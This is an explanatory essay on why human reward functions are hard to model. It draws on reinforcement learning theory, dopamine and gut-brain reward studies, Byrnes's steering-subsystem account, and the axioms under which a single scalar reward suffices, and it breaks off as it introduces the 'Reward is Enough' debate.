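# Why human reward functions are hard to model

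## What a reward function is and whether humans have one

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens to an agent, with positive numbers for good events, negative numbers for bad ones, and zero for everything else. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a field between computer science and psychology that studies how animals and machines can improve their behaviour by trial and error. Engineers routinely write reward functions for machines, but nobody has written a complete one for a human, and four properties of human reward seem to make this difficult. Human rewards come in many kinds, from food to company to the answer to a puzzle. They depend on what the body needs at the moment. They also depend on context, meaning the other things on offer now or recently. Finally, they change over a lifetime. Whether these properties rule out a single model depends largely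 on how one defines a reward function and what the model is for.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the example of a person in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge has a 0.9 probability of leading to a chocolate bar.

The *state* is everything about the situation that the person's choices and rewards may depend on, such as being in the kitchen, the freezer being shut, and perhaps being hungry. The *actions* are the things the person can do, such as opening the freezer or walking to the shop. After each action, the state changes and the person receives a number, the *reward signal*. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls whatever produces this number the "critic". The *reward function* is the rule by which the critic converts the state into the number. Rigoli's function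 gives the fridge 0 and the chocolate 10, so this example gives the freezer 0 and the ice cream 10.

The agent's aim is the largest total over time, which may mean giving up something now. In most versions of the theory later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which gives the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward signal, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9. Opening the freezer brings 0 at the first step and then, nine times in ten, a reward of 10 at the second, so its expected discounted sum is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The shop certainly has ice cream, but if the person gets to eat it only at the tenth step, the sum is 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.9. The freezer wins.

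Nobody does this arithmetic from scratch every evening. The agent stores an estimate of how much reward each state tends to lead to, its *learned value*, and corrects the estimate with experience. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the correction with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets a piece of cheese worth 1. The rule compares what the mouse expected with what it found:

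δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the learned value of the earlier state (the sound), V(s′) is that of the later state, r is the reward, and δ is the *prediction error*. On the first trial the mouse expects nothing, so δ is 1. If it moves its estimate halfway towards the true value each time, the value of the sound goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the errors shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched the prediction error to the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which respond strongly to an unexpected reward and hardly at all to an expected one. That match is a large part of the reason neuroscientists take reinforcement learning seriously as an account of brains. A burst of dopamine is therefore a poor measure of reward itself, since a fully expected ice cream produces little dopamine.

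Some people in the field believe the much stronger *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, and theorists have proved under what conditions it holds. Even if the hypothesis were false, a human could have a reward function and learn from it, because some human purposes might have nothing to do with that function.

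### What reward is not

The word "reward" can be confusing, and ice cream helps clarify it. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists food, sex and some kinds of social contact as rewarding from birth. Ice cream belongs with books, sports and particular friendships, which people must learn to value. A child who has never had ice cream has no reason to run towards an ice cream van. After a few cones, the child runs towards it because the van, like the look of the cone, now has a learned value.

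Sung and Small (2025) argue in *In defense of pleasure* that even a delicious flavour is a learned reinforcer. In their account, the primary reward comes after swallowing, when the upper intestine detects nutrients or a vein leading to the liver registers energy use, and nerves signal this to the brain's dopamine system. Barto cites evidence that animals have taste preferences from early infancy, which is hard to reconcile with flavour being an entirely learned reward. But innate taste preferences and rewards from digestion can probably coexist. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes that earlier signals, such as taste, speed up learning and guide behaviour in advance, while signals from digestion sustain the habit. An innate taste for sweetness could lead an animal to start eating a food, and signals from the gut could determine whether it keeps eating that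 food over time.

Sung and Small's evidence also separates reward from *pleasure*. The gut signals are mostly unconscious, and in human experiments they increased how much people ate of a flavour independently of how much people said they liked it. Rigoli describes late-stage drug users who crave a drug intensely but get little enjoyment from it, and associates the reward function with the craving. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, which uses eating ice cream as a textbook case of an experience that feels good, is more cautious. It leaves open whether pleasure is reward itself, the signal of reward, or just one kind of reward.

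A *preference* is a comparison, such as wanting ice cream more than sorbet. It depends on beliefs as well as rewards (someone who thinks the ice cream tub holds frozen soup won't choose it), and it can change without any new reward. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent with ordinary desires and a little demon that keeps altering them. In this picture, the preferences belong to the agent and the reward function describes the demon.

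*Utility* looks closer to reward because it is also a number, but a utility function ranks outcomes, including ones the person will never experience. Someone can care a great deal that there will be ice cream at a great-grandchild's birthday party long after their own death, though they will never receive a reward signal from it. Barto notes that reinforcement learning starts from a given reward signal and so bypasses utility theory, which relates numbers to preferences. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that, in artificial agents, reward causes changes in the learner, and that a learner shaped by reward need not end up wanting reward.

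The last term is *fitness*, or expected reproductive success, which animals can't sense directly. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes evolution as giving animals sensors for features of their surroundings that affect fitness, such as sweetness, and attaching reward to what the sensors detect. A third bowl of ice cream can therefore be rewarding without increasing the number of descendants a person has. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found in simulations that the reward functions that best served fitness differed from fitness itself.

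### The reward paradox

The source of reward is easy to identify in a video game. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) uses the example of Ms. Pac-Man. A program learning the game receives the change in score directly, through an input separate from the picture of the maze. The game's designers decided how many points a pellet is worth, so the program only has to collect them.

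Natural environments don't give animals rewards the way a game gives a player points. A person senses the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace just as they sense the colour of wallpaper, and animals do not obviously have a separate channel for information about how well they are doing. An animal therefore has to work out how good an event is from what it senses. This conflicts with how reinforcement learning theorists treat reward, as something the environment gives to the agent. Juechems and Summerfield call this conflict the reward paradox.

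One could reply that evolution designed the human reward function. Brains contain old, fast, automatic machinery that turns certain sensations into reward signals. Juechems and Summerfield accept that this is true of hunger and fatigue, but they doubt that it covers enough of what people value. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person, and a theorist can handle that by treating hunger as part of the environment the agent observes. But the hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. The theorist would then have to decide whether nerves and moral convictions are part of the environment too.

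Barto's answer, already in print by then, is in effect yes. The mistake, Barto argues, is to identify the agent of the theory with the whole animal. The agent is only the component inside the animal that learns from reward. Everything else counts as its environment, and that environment has two parts, one outside the skin and one inside, so that the state at time t becomes a pair:

sₜ = (internal stateₜ, external stateₜ)

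The critic, which produces the reward signal, is part of the internal environment. When a thirsty person drinks, the reward signal depends on both the internal and external environments. When someone recalls a happy memory, it may depend on the internal environment alone. Barto includes memories, beliefs and knowledge in the internal environment, along with blood sugar and hormones. Like Barto, Singh and colleagues conclude that all rewards are internal.

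This works formally and resolves the paradox, but it leaves the critic's rule unspecified, which was the hard part. If the critic responds to moral convictions, a vegetarian's reward function takes much of the vegetarian's mind as input, including things the person learned, perhaps with the help of earlier rewards. The modeller then has to decide where to draw the line between the rule and the results of learning under it. Butlin objects that Barto's agents are homunculi, little creatures inside the head, and that on this view direct stimulation of the brain could supply a high-reward life. Juechems and Summerfield instead define reward by progress towards internal goals, so that a person computes it by comparing where they are with where they want to be.

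### Butlin's definition

Butlin observes that a reward function has two roles in the standard theory. It defines the best behaviour as whatever maximises reward, and it describes the evaluative feedback from which the agent learns. Based on the second role, Butlin says a human reward function would be a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purposes of value learning.

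The word "innate" matters because people also learn from things they have learned to value. For example, a child who has learned to value the chime of an ice-cream van can then learn to stand at the corner where the chime is loudest, without getting any ice cream in the process. If the definition left out "innate", the chime would count as part of the reward function, along with nearly everything else people learn to value.

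Butlin then claims that the reward function holds a person's most fundamental values, and that all their other values developed from these and depend on circumstance. A child who loves ice cream would never have come to love it in a village with no freezers, but would still have been disposed to find food rewarding and could have learned to love something else. This claim is about where values come from, and gives no reason to think that the fundamental values matter more to the person or should take priority when they conflict with learned ones. Butlin finds grounds for both optimism and pessimism about whether the fundamental values describe a good life. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes the opposite choice and identifies human values with mental representations of the brain's value function, which is learned.

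Rigoli thinks it is a mistake to restrict the reward function to innate rewards, at least for the function people consult when they decide. The main evidence is a 2005 experiment on rats by Parkinson and colleagues. The rats first learned that a cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so that the sugar lost its appeal. When the rats later got a lever that produced the cue but no food, they still pressed it. If they had wanted the cue only as a route to sugar, they should have stopped, so Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself and part of the reward function.

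The experiment challenges the idea that animals pursue learned things purely as means, but it is less clear that it challenges Butlin's definition. A defender could say that spoiling the sugar didn't change the value the animals had already learned to give the cue, just as a man may still feel cheerful when he hears the ice cream van years after ice cream began to disagree with him. On that reading, the innate function is unchanged. Rigoli and Butlin may be using the same term for different things, Rigoli for what a person treats as an end when choosing and Butlin for what trained the person to treat it that way.

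De Font-Reaulx bases a position on this gap. If reward means innate signals from food, sex and injury, then science and love are roundabout ways of getting more of them, which few people believe about themselves. Reward could instead mean achieving one's acquired goals. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) leans this way, describing people as flexible creators of ad hoc reward functions to suit their current goals. But if people acquire those goals by learning, that learning needed a target of its own. De Font-Reaulx proposes that innate reward signals are *evidence* about "basic value", a further quantity that the mind tries to estimate and pursue. The signals can mislead. When the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, the estimates never settle on the right answer. This explains why someone can enjoy ice cream and distrust the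 enjoyment. However, de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in motivation, which doesn't tell a modeller how to write it down.

### Whether there is such a function to find

Butlin has two doubts about whether humans have reward functions in this sense. One is that people might have several. Most researchers accept that people learn values through several systems at once, and these systems might use different reward functions. Barto similarly allows in a footnote that one organism might contain many agents, each with its own reward signal. This is more a reason to doubt that humans have a single reward function than to doubt that they have any. A person with three reward functions would be harder to model than a person with one, and the modeller would also need to know which system controls behaviour at a given time.

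Butlin's other doubt is more basic: reinforcement learning may be the wrong theory of how people learn and choose, in which case there may be no reward function at all. There is new evidence on this since 2021. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options, each paying between 1 and 100 points, with the payoffs drifting over time. They fitted models to most of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best conventional reinforcement learning model, which keeps one running estimate per option and adjusts it after each payoff, predicted 60.6% of choices, compared with 25% by chance. A flexible neural network with a free-form memory predicted 68.3%.

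They then looked for the source of the gap. Letting the conventional model use any updating rule, while keeping its basic layout, got it to 60.8%, which was no meaningful improvement. Letting it take account of the estimates for the other three options raised it to 65.4%. It matched the network, at 68.3%, only when they gave it a separate, richer memory of past rewards and actions. Instead of updating old estimates step by step, this last model turned each payoff directly into a value, and the same payoff could yield very different values depending on what had come before.

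The psychologist Anne Collins challenges the standard account on different grounds. According to SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), she argues that what looks like reinforcement learning in the laboratory is sometimes a mixture of short-term working memory, which registers whether outcomes were good or bad, and habit, which ignores outcomes. Together they produce behaviour like that of a learner who computes values, though neither process computes them.

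These results are serious evidence against a popular theory of *learning*, but they bear much less on reward. In Eckstein and colleagues' task, the reward was a number of points on a screen. The experimenters chose it and gave it to every model, so the comparison tested models of what people do with rewards, not of what people find rewarding. Collins's working memory still needs some rule for sorting outcomes into good and bad. Taken literally, Butlin's definition would fail if people did no value learning, because it mentions value learning, but it would survive if that term were replaced with "learning". In a reply, the person who wrote *We need a field of reward function design* makes a similar point about brains in general. Brains do not run the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under the name "reinforcement learning", but the case that they do reinforcement learning is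 much easier to make on a broad definition, close to the old psychological law that satisfying results strengthen the actions before them. The broad definition is enough for a human reward function to exist, but it doesn't imply that the function is simple or that there is only one.

### Three jobs for a model

"Modelling human reward" can mean writing the rule down, by listing everything reward depends on and how much reward each case gives. It can also mean predicting what people will choose, or recovering the rule from their behaviour, which is what many people in AI safety want to do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the standard aim as getting a machine to form its own copy of how much a person values each outcome, based on what that person does. Those values include learned ones, so even a perfect copy would not be a reward function in Butlin's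 sense. The method also needs an assumption connecting choices to values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the usual one, that people act roughly so as to satisfy preferences which a utility or reward function can represent.

Success at one job does not ensure success at the others. Eckstein and colleagues' network is the best predictor in their study, but it doesn't specify what any participant finds rewarding. Even a perfect list of innate rewards would not be enough to predict whether a given person will open the freezer tonight, since that also depends on what the person has learned.

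The four properties make different tasks difficult. The variety of rewards mainly makes the rule hard to write down, because the list has to be complete and has to put a meal and a friendship on one scale. A predictor doesn't need that scale as long as new situations resemble old ones. Variety makes the rule hard to recover from people's choices when they seldom trade one kind of reward for another, because their choices then provide no information about the rate of exchange.

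What a person finds rewarding depends on bodily needs, and a reward function can account for this by taking hunger as an input. But an observer can't see how hungry the person is, which makes the function hard to infer from behavior. If someone leaves the ice cream in the freezer, they may dislike it or they may have just eaten a large dinner.

Context dependence affects prediction, as the rise from 60.8% to 65.4% suggests, but a flexible enough predictor can account for it. It is a bigger problem for the other two uses. If the value of ice cream depends on what else is in the freezer, a rule that gives ice cream a fixed value has the wrong form, and a value inferred from one set of options may be wrong for another.

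Change over time is a problem for all three. A written rule goes out of date unless it includes whatever drives the change, and a predictor trained on last year's choices may not predict the person's choices now. Recovery is probably affected most, because many reward functions fit a few choices and telling them apart takes a great deal of behaviour. People produce behaviour slowly, so the function may have changed before the observer has seen enough.

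## Many kinds of reward and whether one number can hold them

There is no agreed list of what humans find rewarding from birth. Food, water, warmth, sex, company and relief from pain appear on most versions. An essay in the magazine Asterisk adds play, exploration, mimicry and attraction to certain kinds of mate, and allows for many more unnamed signals. The entries can also be broken down further. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe food as a family of objectives, since an animal needs many nutrients. They note that salt alone triggers taste receptors, signals from inside the body and detectors of how concentrated the blood is.

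The number of kinds of reward therefore depends on how finely they are divided. One workable test is whether an experimenter can abolish one reward and leave the other intact, and by that test ice cream provides at least two kinds of reward.

### Fat, sugar and water

McDougle, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Separate gut-brain circuits for fat and sugar reinforcement combine to promote overeating*, delivered sugar or fat into the intestines of mice while recording from single neurons of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the gut to the brain. Few neurons responded to both. The researchers then destroyed the fat-sensing neurons in some mice and the sugar-sensing neurons in others, and gave them new flavours while delivering fat or sugar straight into the stomach. Normal mice learn to prefer flavours paired with either nutrient. Mice without fat-sensing neurons learned to prefer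 the flavour paired with sugar but not the one paired with fat, and mice without sugar-sensing neurons did the reverse.

In another test, mice could poke their noses into either of two holes. Poking one of them switched on a light that activated fat-sensing neurons in one group of mice and sugar-sensing neurons in another. After three days of training, both groups favoured that hole and control mice did not, so activating either set of neurons is enough to reward a mouse.

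The fat and sugar pathways both trigger dopamine release in the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. With calories held equal, fat and sugar together released more dopamine, and led to more eating, than either did alone. If the reward from ice cream were a weighted sum of its fat and sugar, a mixture's reward would fall between those of fat alone and sugar alone at the same calories. So the formula must be nonlinear, for instance with an extra term for the combination, but its output can still be one number.

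Thirst seems to have its own reward pathway. Mice quickly learn to prefer one fluid to another purely because it rehydrates them better, but they fail to learn this if experimenters silence certain dopamine neurons after the mice have drunk. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* lists hydration, along with energy and nutrients, as a source of primary reward. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) cite that work as evidence that several independent reward pathways lead into the dopamine system, and they count this against the idea of a single reward. It is weak evidence against a single reward, because the brain might still combine the signals from separate pathways into one total.

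### Twenty kinds of dopamine neuron

Dopamine was the natural candidate for combining different rewards into one number, because in the classic theory all dopamine neurons broadcast the same prediction error. The fruit fly doesn't fit that theory well. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* (2014) identified 20 types of dopamine neuron in the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. Each type sends fibres to only one or two of the 15 compartments there. A later wiring diagram, *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, shows about the same number of types.

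A follow-up experiment suggests that these twenty types of dopamine neuron are not twenty separate rewards. In *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, Aso and Rubin (2016) used light to switch on one type at a time while training flies to associate it with an odour. The resulting memories differed in how much training they needed, how fast they faded and how easily new ones replaced them. A single type could create an unpleasant memory, weaken one, or create a pleasant memory, depending on whether it fired before or after the odour. At least some of the differences between types are therefore in how flies learn, so the number of types is weak evidence of how many things flies find good.

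Mammals also have varied dopamine neurons. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists reports of subtypes that respond to good events, bad events, novelty, threat or movement. In the most detailed example, mice ran down a virtual corridor while towers appeared on the left and right, and they got water for turning towards the side where more had appeared. As the mice ran, different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position, the angle of its view, or a tower on one side. When the water arrived, the neurons responded much more alike.

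A model of *feature-specific prediction errors* explains this pattern. As *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes it, different dopamine neurons calculate different errors because each receives a different subset of the features of the situation. In the simplest version, neuron i reports

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s))

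where r is the reward, N is the number of neurons, φᵢ is the strength of one feature (say, a tower on the left), and wᵢ is how strongly that feature has come to predict reward. Suppose a tower appears and no water has come yet. One neuron might report +0.4 and another −0.1, which looks like disagreement, but they are parts of a total error of +0.3. Adding up all N neurons gives back exactly the old formula for δ.

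Hamidi and Deacon include these feature-specific errors in their evidence against a single reward. But the reward r in the equation is the same for every neuron. The model splits up the prediction to explain how neurons can look so different while a single reward trains them all. It does not explain why some dopamine neurons, especially in regions further apart, differ in how they respond to rewards and punishments themselves.

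Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, changed either the number of drops a rat was expecting or their flavour. Dopamine neurons fired more to extra drops, as the classic theory predicts, but they also fired more when only the flavour changed. If dopamine measured only whether a reward was better or worse than expected, a swap between equally good flavours should not affect it. The rats' dopamine seems to carry some information about what arrived as well as how good it was.

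### A common currency, or none

Someone who is both hungry and lonely may have to choose between eating and going out to see a friend. The oldest argument for a common currency in the brain is that such choices require comparing the options on a single scale. The neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher made the best-known case for a common currency in 2012, drawing on brain scans in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with how much people valued goods as different as food and money. Some conditioning experiments also fit this idea. An animal that already expects one good outcome may learn little about a new cue when a different good outcome arrives in its place, as if the two were interchangeable.

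Vamplew and colleagues accept that something like a common currency may exist in that region, but object that the exchange rate keeps changing, because food is worth more to the hungry and drink to the thirsty. This seems a poor objection to a common currency, since exchange rates between real currencies also change constantly. Hamidi and Deacon concede that a function can handle the changing rate if its inputs include hunger and thirst.

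Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute economic value at all. People and animals could instead learn directly which action to take in which situation, or compare options one feature at a time. Someone who always buys the cheaper sandwich unless it contains egg chooses without giving either sandwich a score. Brain activity that seems to track value might instead track something that goes along with it, such as how much attention an option attracts.

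The scans can't settle this, since they show that activity rises and falls with value, not that the brain uses that activity to compare options. But the dispute matters less for a reward function than it first appears. An animal that learns actions directly still needs something to mark the results as good or bad, as Collins's working memory does. A number can also describe choices that weren't made by computing one, as long as the choices are consistent enough. The reward hypothesis theorem below gives the exact consistency conditions.

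### Rewards set off by a thought

The rewards discussed so far all start with something entering the body or reaching the senses, but people also seem to get rewards from thoughts alone. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives the example of someone who is puzzled by a remark from an important person and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The pleasure comes when they realise this, though nothing around them has changed.

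It is hard to see how an innate reward function could do this, because genes can't contain the concept of an important scientist, let alone pick out the neurons that will represent one in a particular adult. Byrnes's solution is to divide the brain into two subsystems. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It produces reward signals and reflexes, and has its own crude senses, including an innate visual system that detects movement, faces and threats. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world from experience.

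Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, sit between the learning and steering subsystems. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing. At first it receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Connections that help it predict the reaction survive and the rest fade. Eventually the predictor responds to whatever thoughts tend to come before that reaction, and the steering subsystem can use its output without interpreting the thoughts themselves.

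In Byrnes's account, the predictor comes before the reward signal, and an example with spiders shows why this matters. Suppose the innate machinery can detect a large spider in view and respond with a negative reward, but cannot directly detect one that the person knows is behind the sofa. At first the person avoids the sofa anyway, because the situation resembles seeing a spider. But if only learned values generalise in this way, each minute near the hidden spider passes without any negative reward, and the person gradually learns that unseen spiders are fine. The person could also escape the negative reward from a visible spider by closing their eyes. When the predictor comes before the reward signal, the thought of the spider activates the predictor, the steering subsystem issues a real negative reward, and the person keeps avoiding the sofa.

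A friend's admiration is rewarding when the friend is present. Imagining it brings a fainter version of the same reward, because a predictor has learned to recognise the situation. Byrnes suspects that people give themselves this small reward throughout the day, perhaps ten thousand times, and that the habit is a large part of what we call pride.

Much of this is conjecture, including the number ten thousand and the proposal that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. Even Asterisk's sympathetic essay says the theory isn't fully worked out as biology or as an algorithm. The steering half has firmer support. Mouse studies have found hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and social contact attractive, and a survey of mouse brain cells found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain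 and brainstem. Detailed innate instructions stored in those regions could explain this variety, but so could the regions just having many unrelated jobs.

Another worry is that a system that can reward itself by thinking might do nothing else. Byrnes's remark that imagined approval is weaker than real approval helps a little, but it doesn't explain what keeps imagined approval weaker. That needs explaining because a predictor that triggers the reaction it is predicting could end up confirming its own predictions.

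Songbirds are the best-studied case of a reward that depends on a learned standard. According to Asterisk, a young bird listens to an older tutor, memorizes the tutor's song, and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it, even though no food is involved. A bird of the same species with a different tutor would get a different signal from the same note.

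The signal also depends on the audience. When the bird practises alone, its errors produce sharp corrective feedback. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song as learned so far. The bird's reward function therefore needs the tutor's song and the presence of the mate as inputs. Someone working from the sounds alone would find that identical notes had different effects and might conclude that there was no rule.

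Songbirds show that a brain can generate teaching signals by comparing behaviour with a learned memory. This evidence doesn't establish Byrnes's interpretation that Thought Assessors make the comparison. And since dopamine signals errors, its suppression in front of a mate might mean that the bird has temporarily stopped learning from mistakes, rather than that good notes have stopped being rewarding.

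If Byrnes is roughly right about humans, the rule for producing reward can be innate, as Butlin's definition requires, while much of what the rule responds to is learned. A complete written model would have to include the person's concepts but would still need only one reward number. In Byrnes's account, one of many predictors estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, and most of the others predict things like tears and goosebumps, which nobody has to trade off against each other.

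### What a single number requires

The brain evidence leaves room for one number without establishing it. The mathematical question is whether some goals are impossible to express as the pursuit of a single reward, whatever the brain is like. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly what the reward hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. Such preferences can be expressed with a single reward if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

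1. Completeness. Given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not an option.
2. Transitivity. Someone who prefers ice cream to sorbet and sorbet to soup prefers ice cream to soup.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers ice cream to sorbet also prefers a coin toss between ice cream and soup to a coin toss between sorbet and soup, however biased the coin.
4. Continuity. If sorbet ranks between ice cream and soup, some gamble between ice cream and soup is exactly as good as sorbet for certain.
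5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same experience in front of two possible futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience. The gap can shrink or vanish but can't reverse.

When all five hold, there is a reward r for each step of experience t, and a discount γ for each step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is everything that happens after t, and the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected u. This is the discounted sum from the kitchen example, except that the discount may vary from one experience to another. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the paper provides an algorithm that builds the reward function from the preferences.

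The first four axioms are the ones John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for their theory of utility. These four are enough to give every history a number, and one could define the reward for each step as how much it raises that number. But such a reward might depend on the agent's entire history. The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend only on the latest experience.

Even a modest goal can violate this axiom. Suppose someone wants ice cream exactly once a day and doesn't care whether it comes at lunch or dinner. They prefer a dinner with ice cream if they had none at lunch and a dinner without it if they did, so what happened at lunch reverses their ranking of the two dinners. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation, and Bowling and colleagues trace one family of its counterexamples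 to this axiom. A single reward can still capture the ice cream goal if the situation includes whether there was ice cream at lunch, which is a simple case of state augmentation.

The axioms don't limit how many kinds of good there can be, and the fourth gives a way to put different kinds on one scale. Give an evening with a close friend a score of 1 and an empty evening a score of 0. If a person would be equally happy with a bowl of ice cream or a 40% chance of the evening with the friend, the ice cream scores 0.4. If a glass of water is worth a 10% chance of that evening, it scores 0.1. After a long run the water might score 0.7, which is consistent as long as thirst is counted as part of the situation. Theories of homeostasis similarly combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one measure of how far the body is from where it should be. The variety of human rewards therefore doesn't by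 itself rule out a single number. To rule it out, someone has to find preferences that break an axiom.

Human preferences could plausibly violate completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosophical view that justice and mercy are incomparable. A more ordinary case is a student who can't decide between studying law and studying music. If the two were exactly tied, an extra £50 for choosing law would settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. Such people seem to lack a ranking of the two options rather than being indifferent between them. Hamidi and Deacon also attack completeness, arguing that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that can't be ranked against each other. That may well be true, but it is a less promising objection because completeness only concerns the preferences of one agent.

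A large body of work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others also shows that people's choices break the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from the behaviour they lead to, so people's goals might satisfy the axioms even if they pursue those goals badly. This protects the hypothesis, but it makes a reward function harder to recover from behaviour, because an observer sees only the flawed pursuit.

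### A goal with a limit on risk

Hamidi and Deacon have a better case against the independence axiom. An animal may need to gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Goals that maximise one thing subject to a limit on another can violate the axiom, and Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example.

Suppose the budget allows a 10% risk. Option A yields 10 units of food at 20% risk, and option B yields 4 units at 5% risk. The animal can also stay at home, with no food and no risk. It might toss a fair coin to decide whether to go out, which halves both the expected food and the risk.

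| Plan | Expected food | Risk | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | No |
| B | 4 | 5% | Yes |
| Coin toss: A or home | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| Coin toss: B or home | 2 | 2.5% | Yes |

The animal prefers B to A because A is over the limit. But it prefers the coin toss with A to the coin toss with B, because both are within the limit and the one with A brings more food. Adding the same half chance of staying at home to both plans has reversed its preference. This violates independence, so no reward function that the animal maximises in expectation can produce both choices.

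Continuity also fails. Staying at home ranks below B and above A, but no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as staying at home. Adding A to B improves the plan until the mixture is one part A to two parts B, when the animal expects 6 units of food at exactly 10% risk. With any more A, the plan breaks the risk limit and its value jumps from above that of staying at home to below it.

That one-third mixture is also the best plan available, and the animal has to randomise to follow it. An agent that maximises a single expected reward never needs to randomise, because a mixture can't have a higher expected reward than the best option in it.

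In this example, no fixed penalty for each point of risk can reliably replace the limit. If each percentage point of risk subtracts λ units of food, A is worth 10 − 20λ and B is worth 4 − 5λ. When λ is below 0.4, the animal always chooses A and runs twice the permitted risk. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it always chooses B, which respects the limit but brings in 4 units of food when 6 were possible. Above 0.8, it stays at home and eats nothing. At exactly 0.4, every mixture of A and B is worth 2, so the best plan within the limit only ties with always choosing A, which breaks it.

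A steep penalty is therefore safe but wasteful. It may be a good enough approximation for predicting an animal that rarely gets near its limit. But the right penalty depends on the options. If A's risk were 30%, the tie would come at 0.24 instead of 0.4, so a penalty estimated in one environment would be wrong for the next.

A sharper penalty, zero up to 10% risk and enormous above that, would also reproduce all the preferences in the table. But it applies to the expected risk of the whole plan, calculated before the coin lands. The animal couldn't receive this penalty for anything that happens to it, so it is no longer a reward in the relevant sense.

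The example is weaker as biology because the reversal appears only when the limit applies to an average over chances. If the rule is instead "never go on a trip with more than 10% risk", tossing a coin doesn't make A acceptable, since half the time the animal ends up on a trip with 20% risk. An enormous penalty for each such trip captures this rule, so independence holds and one number is enough. Hamidi and Deacon motivate their limits by pointing out that bodily variables have lethal extremes, but an extreme temperature kills an animal only when the animal actually reaches it. An animal with an even chance of being fatally hot or fatally cold is certain to die, even though its average temperature is healthy.

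Some human goals are better described as limits on an average. An airline may set a target for accidents per million flights, and a person may resolve to drink no more than ten units of alcohol a week on average. People can therefore adopt goals that are hard to express as a single expected reward, but it is much less clear that any *primary* reward takes this form.

Not every attitude to risk causes this problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it will choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. A reward based only on the latest experience can't express this preference, but adding the first result to the state fixes that, as a similar addition did for the ice cream.

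### Whether scalar reward is enough

The argument over whether a single number can represent reward became heated in artificial intelligence in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published *Reward is Enough*. They proposed that maximising a single-number, or *scalar*, reward is enough to explain both natural and artificial intelligence. In a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, they wrote that such a signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regarded methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

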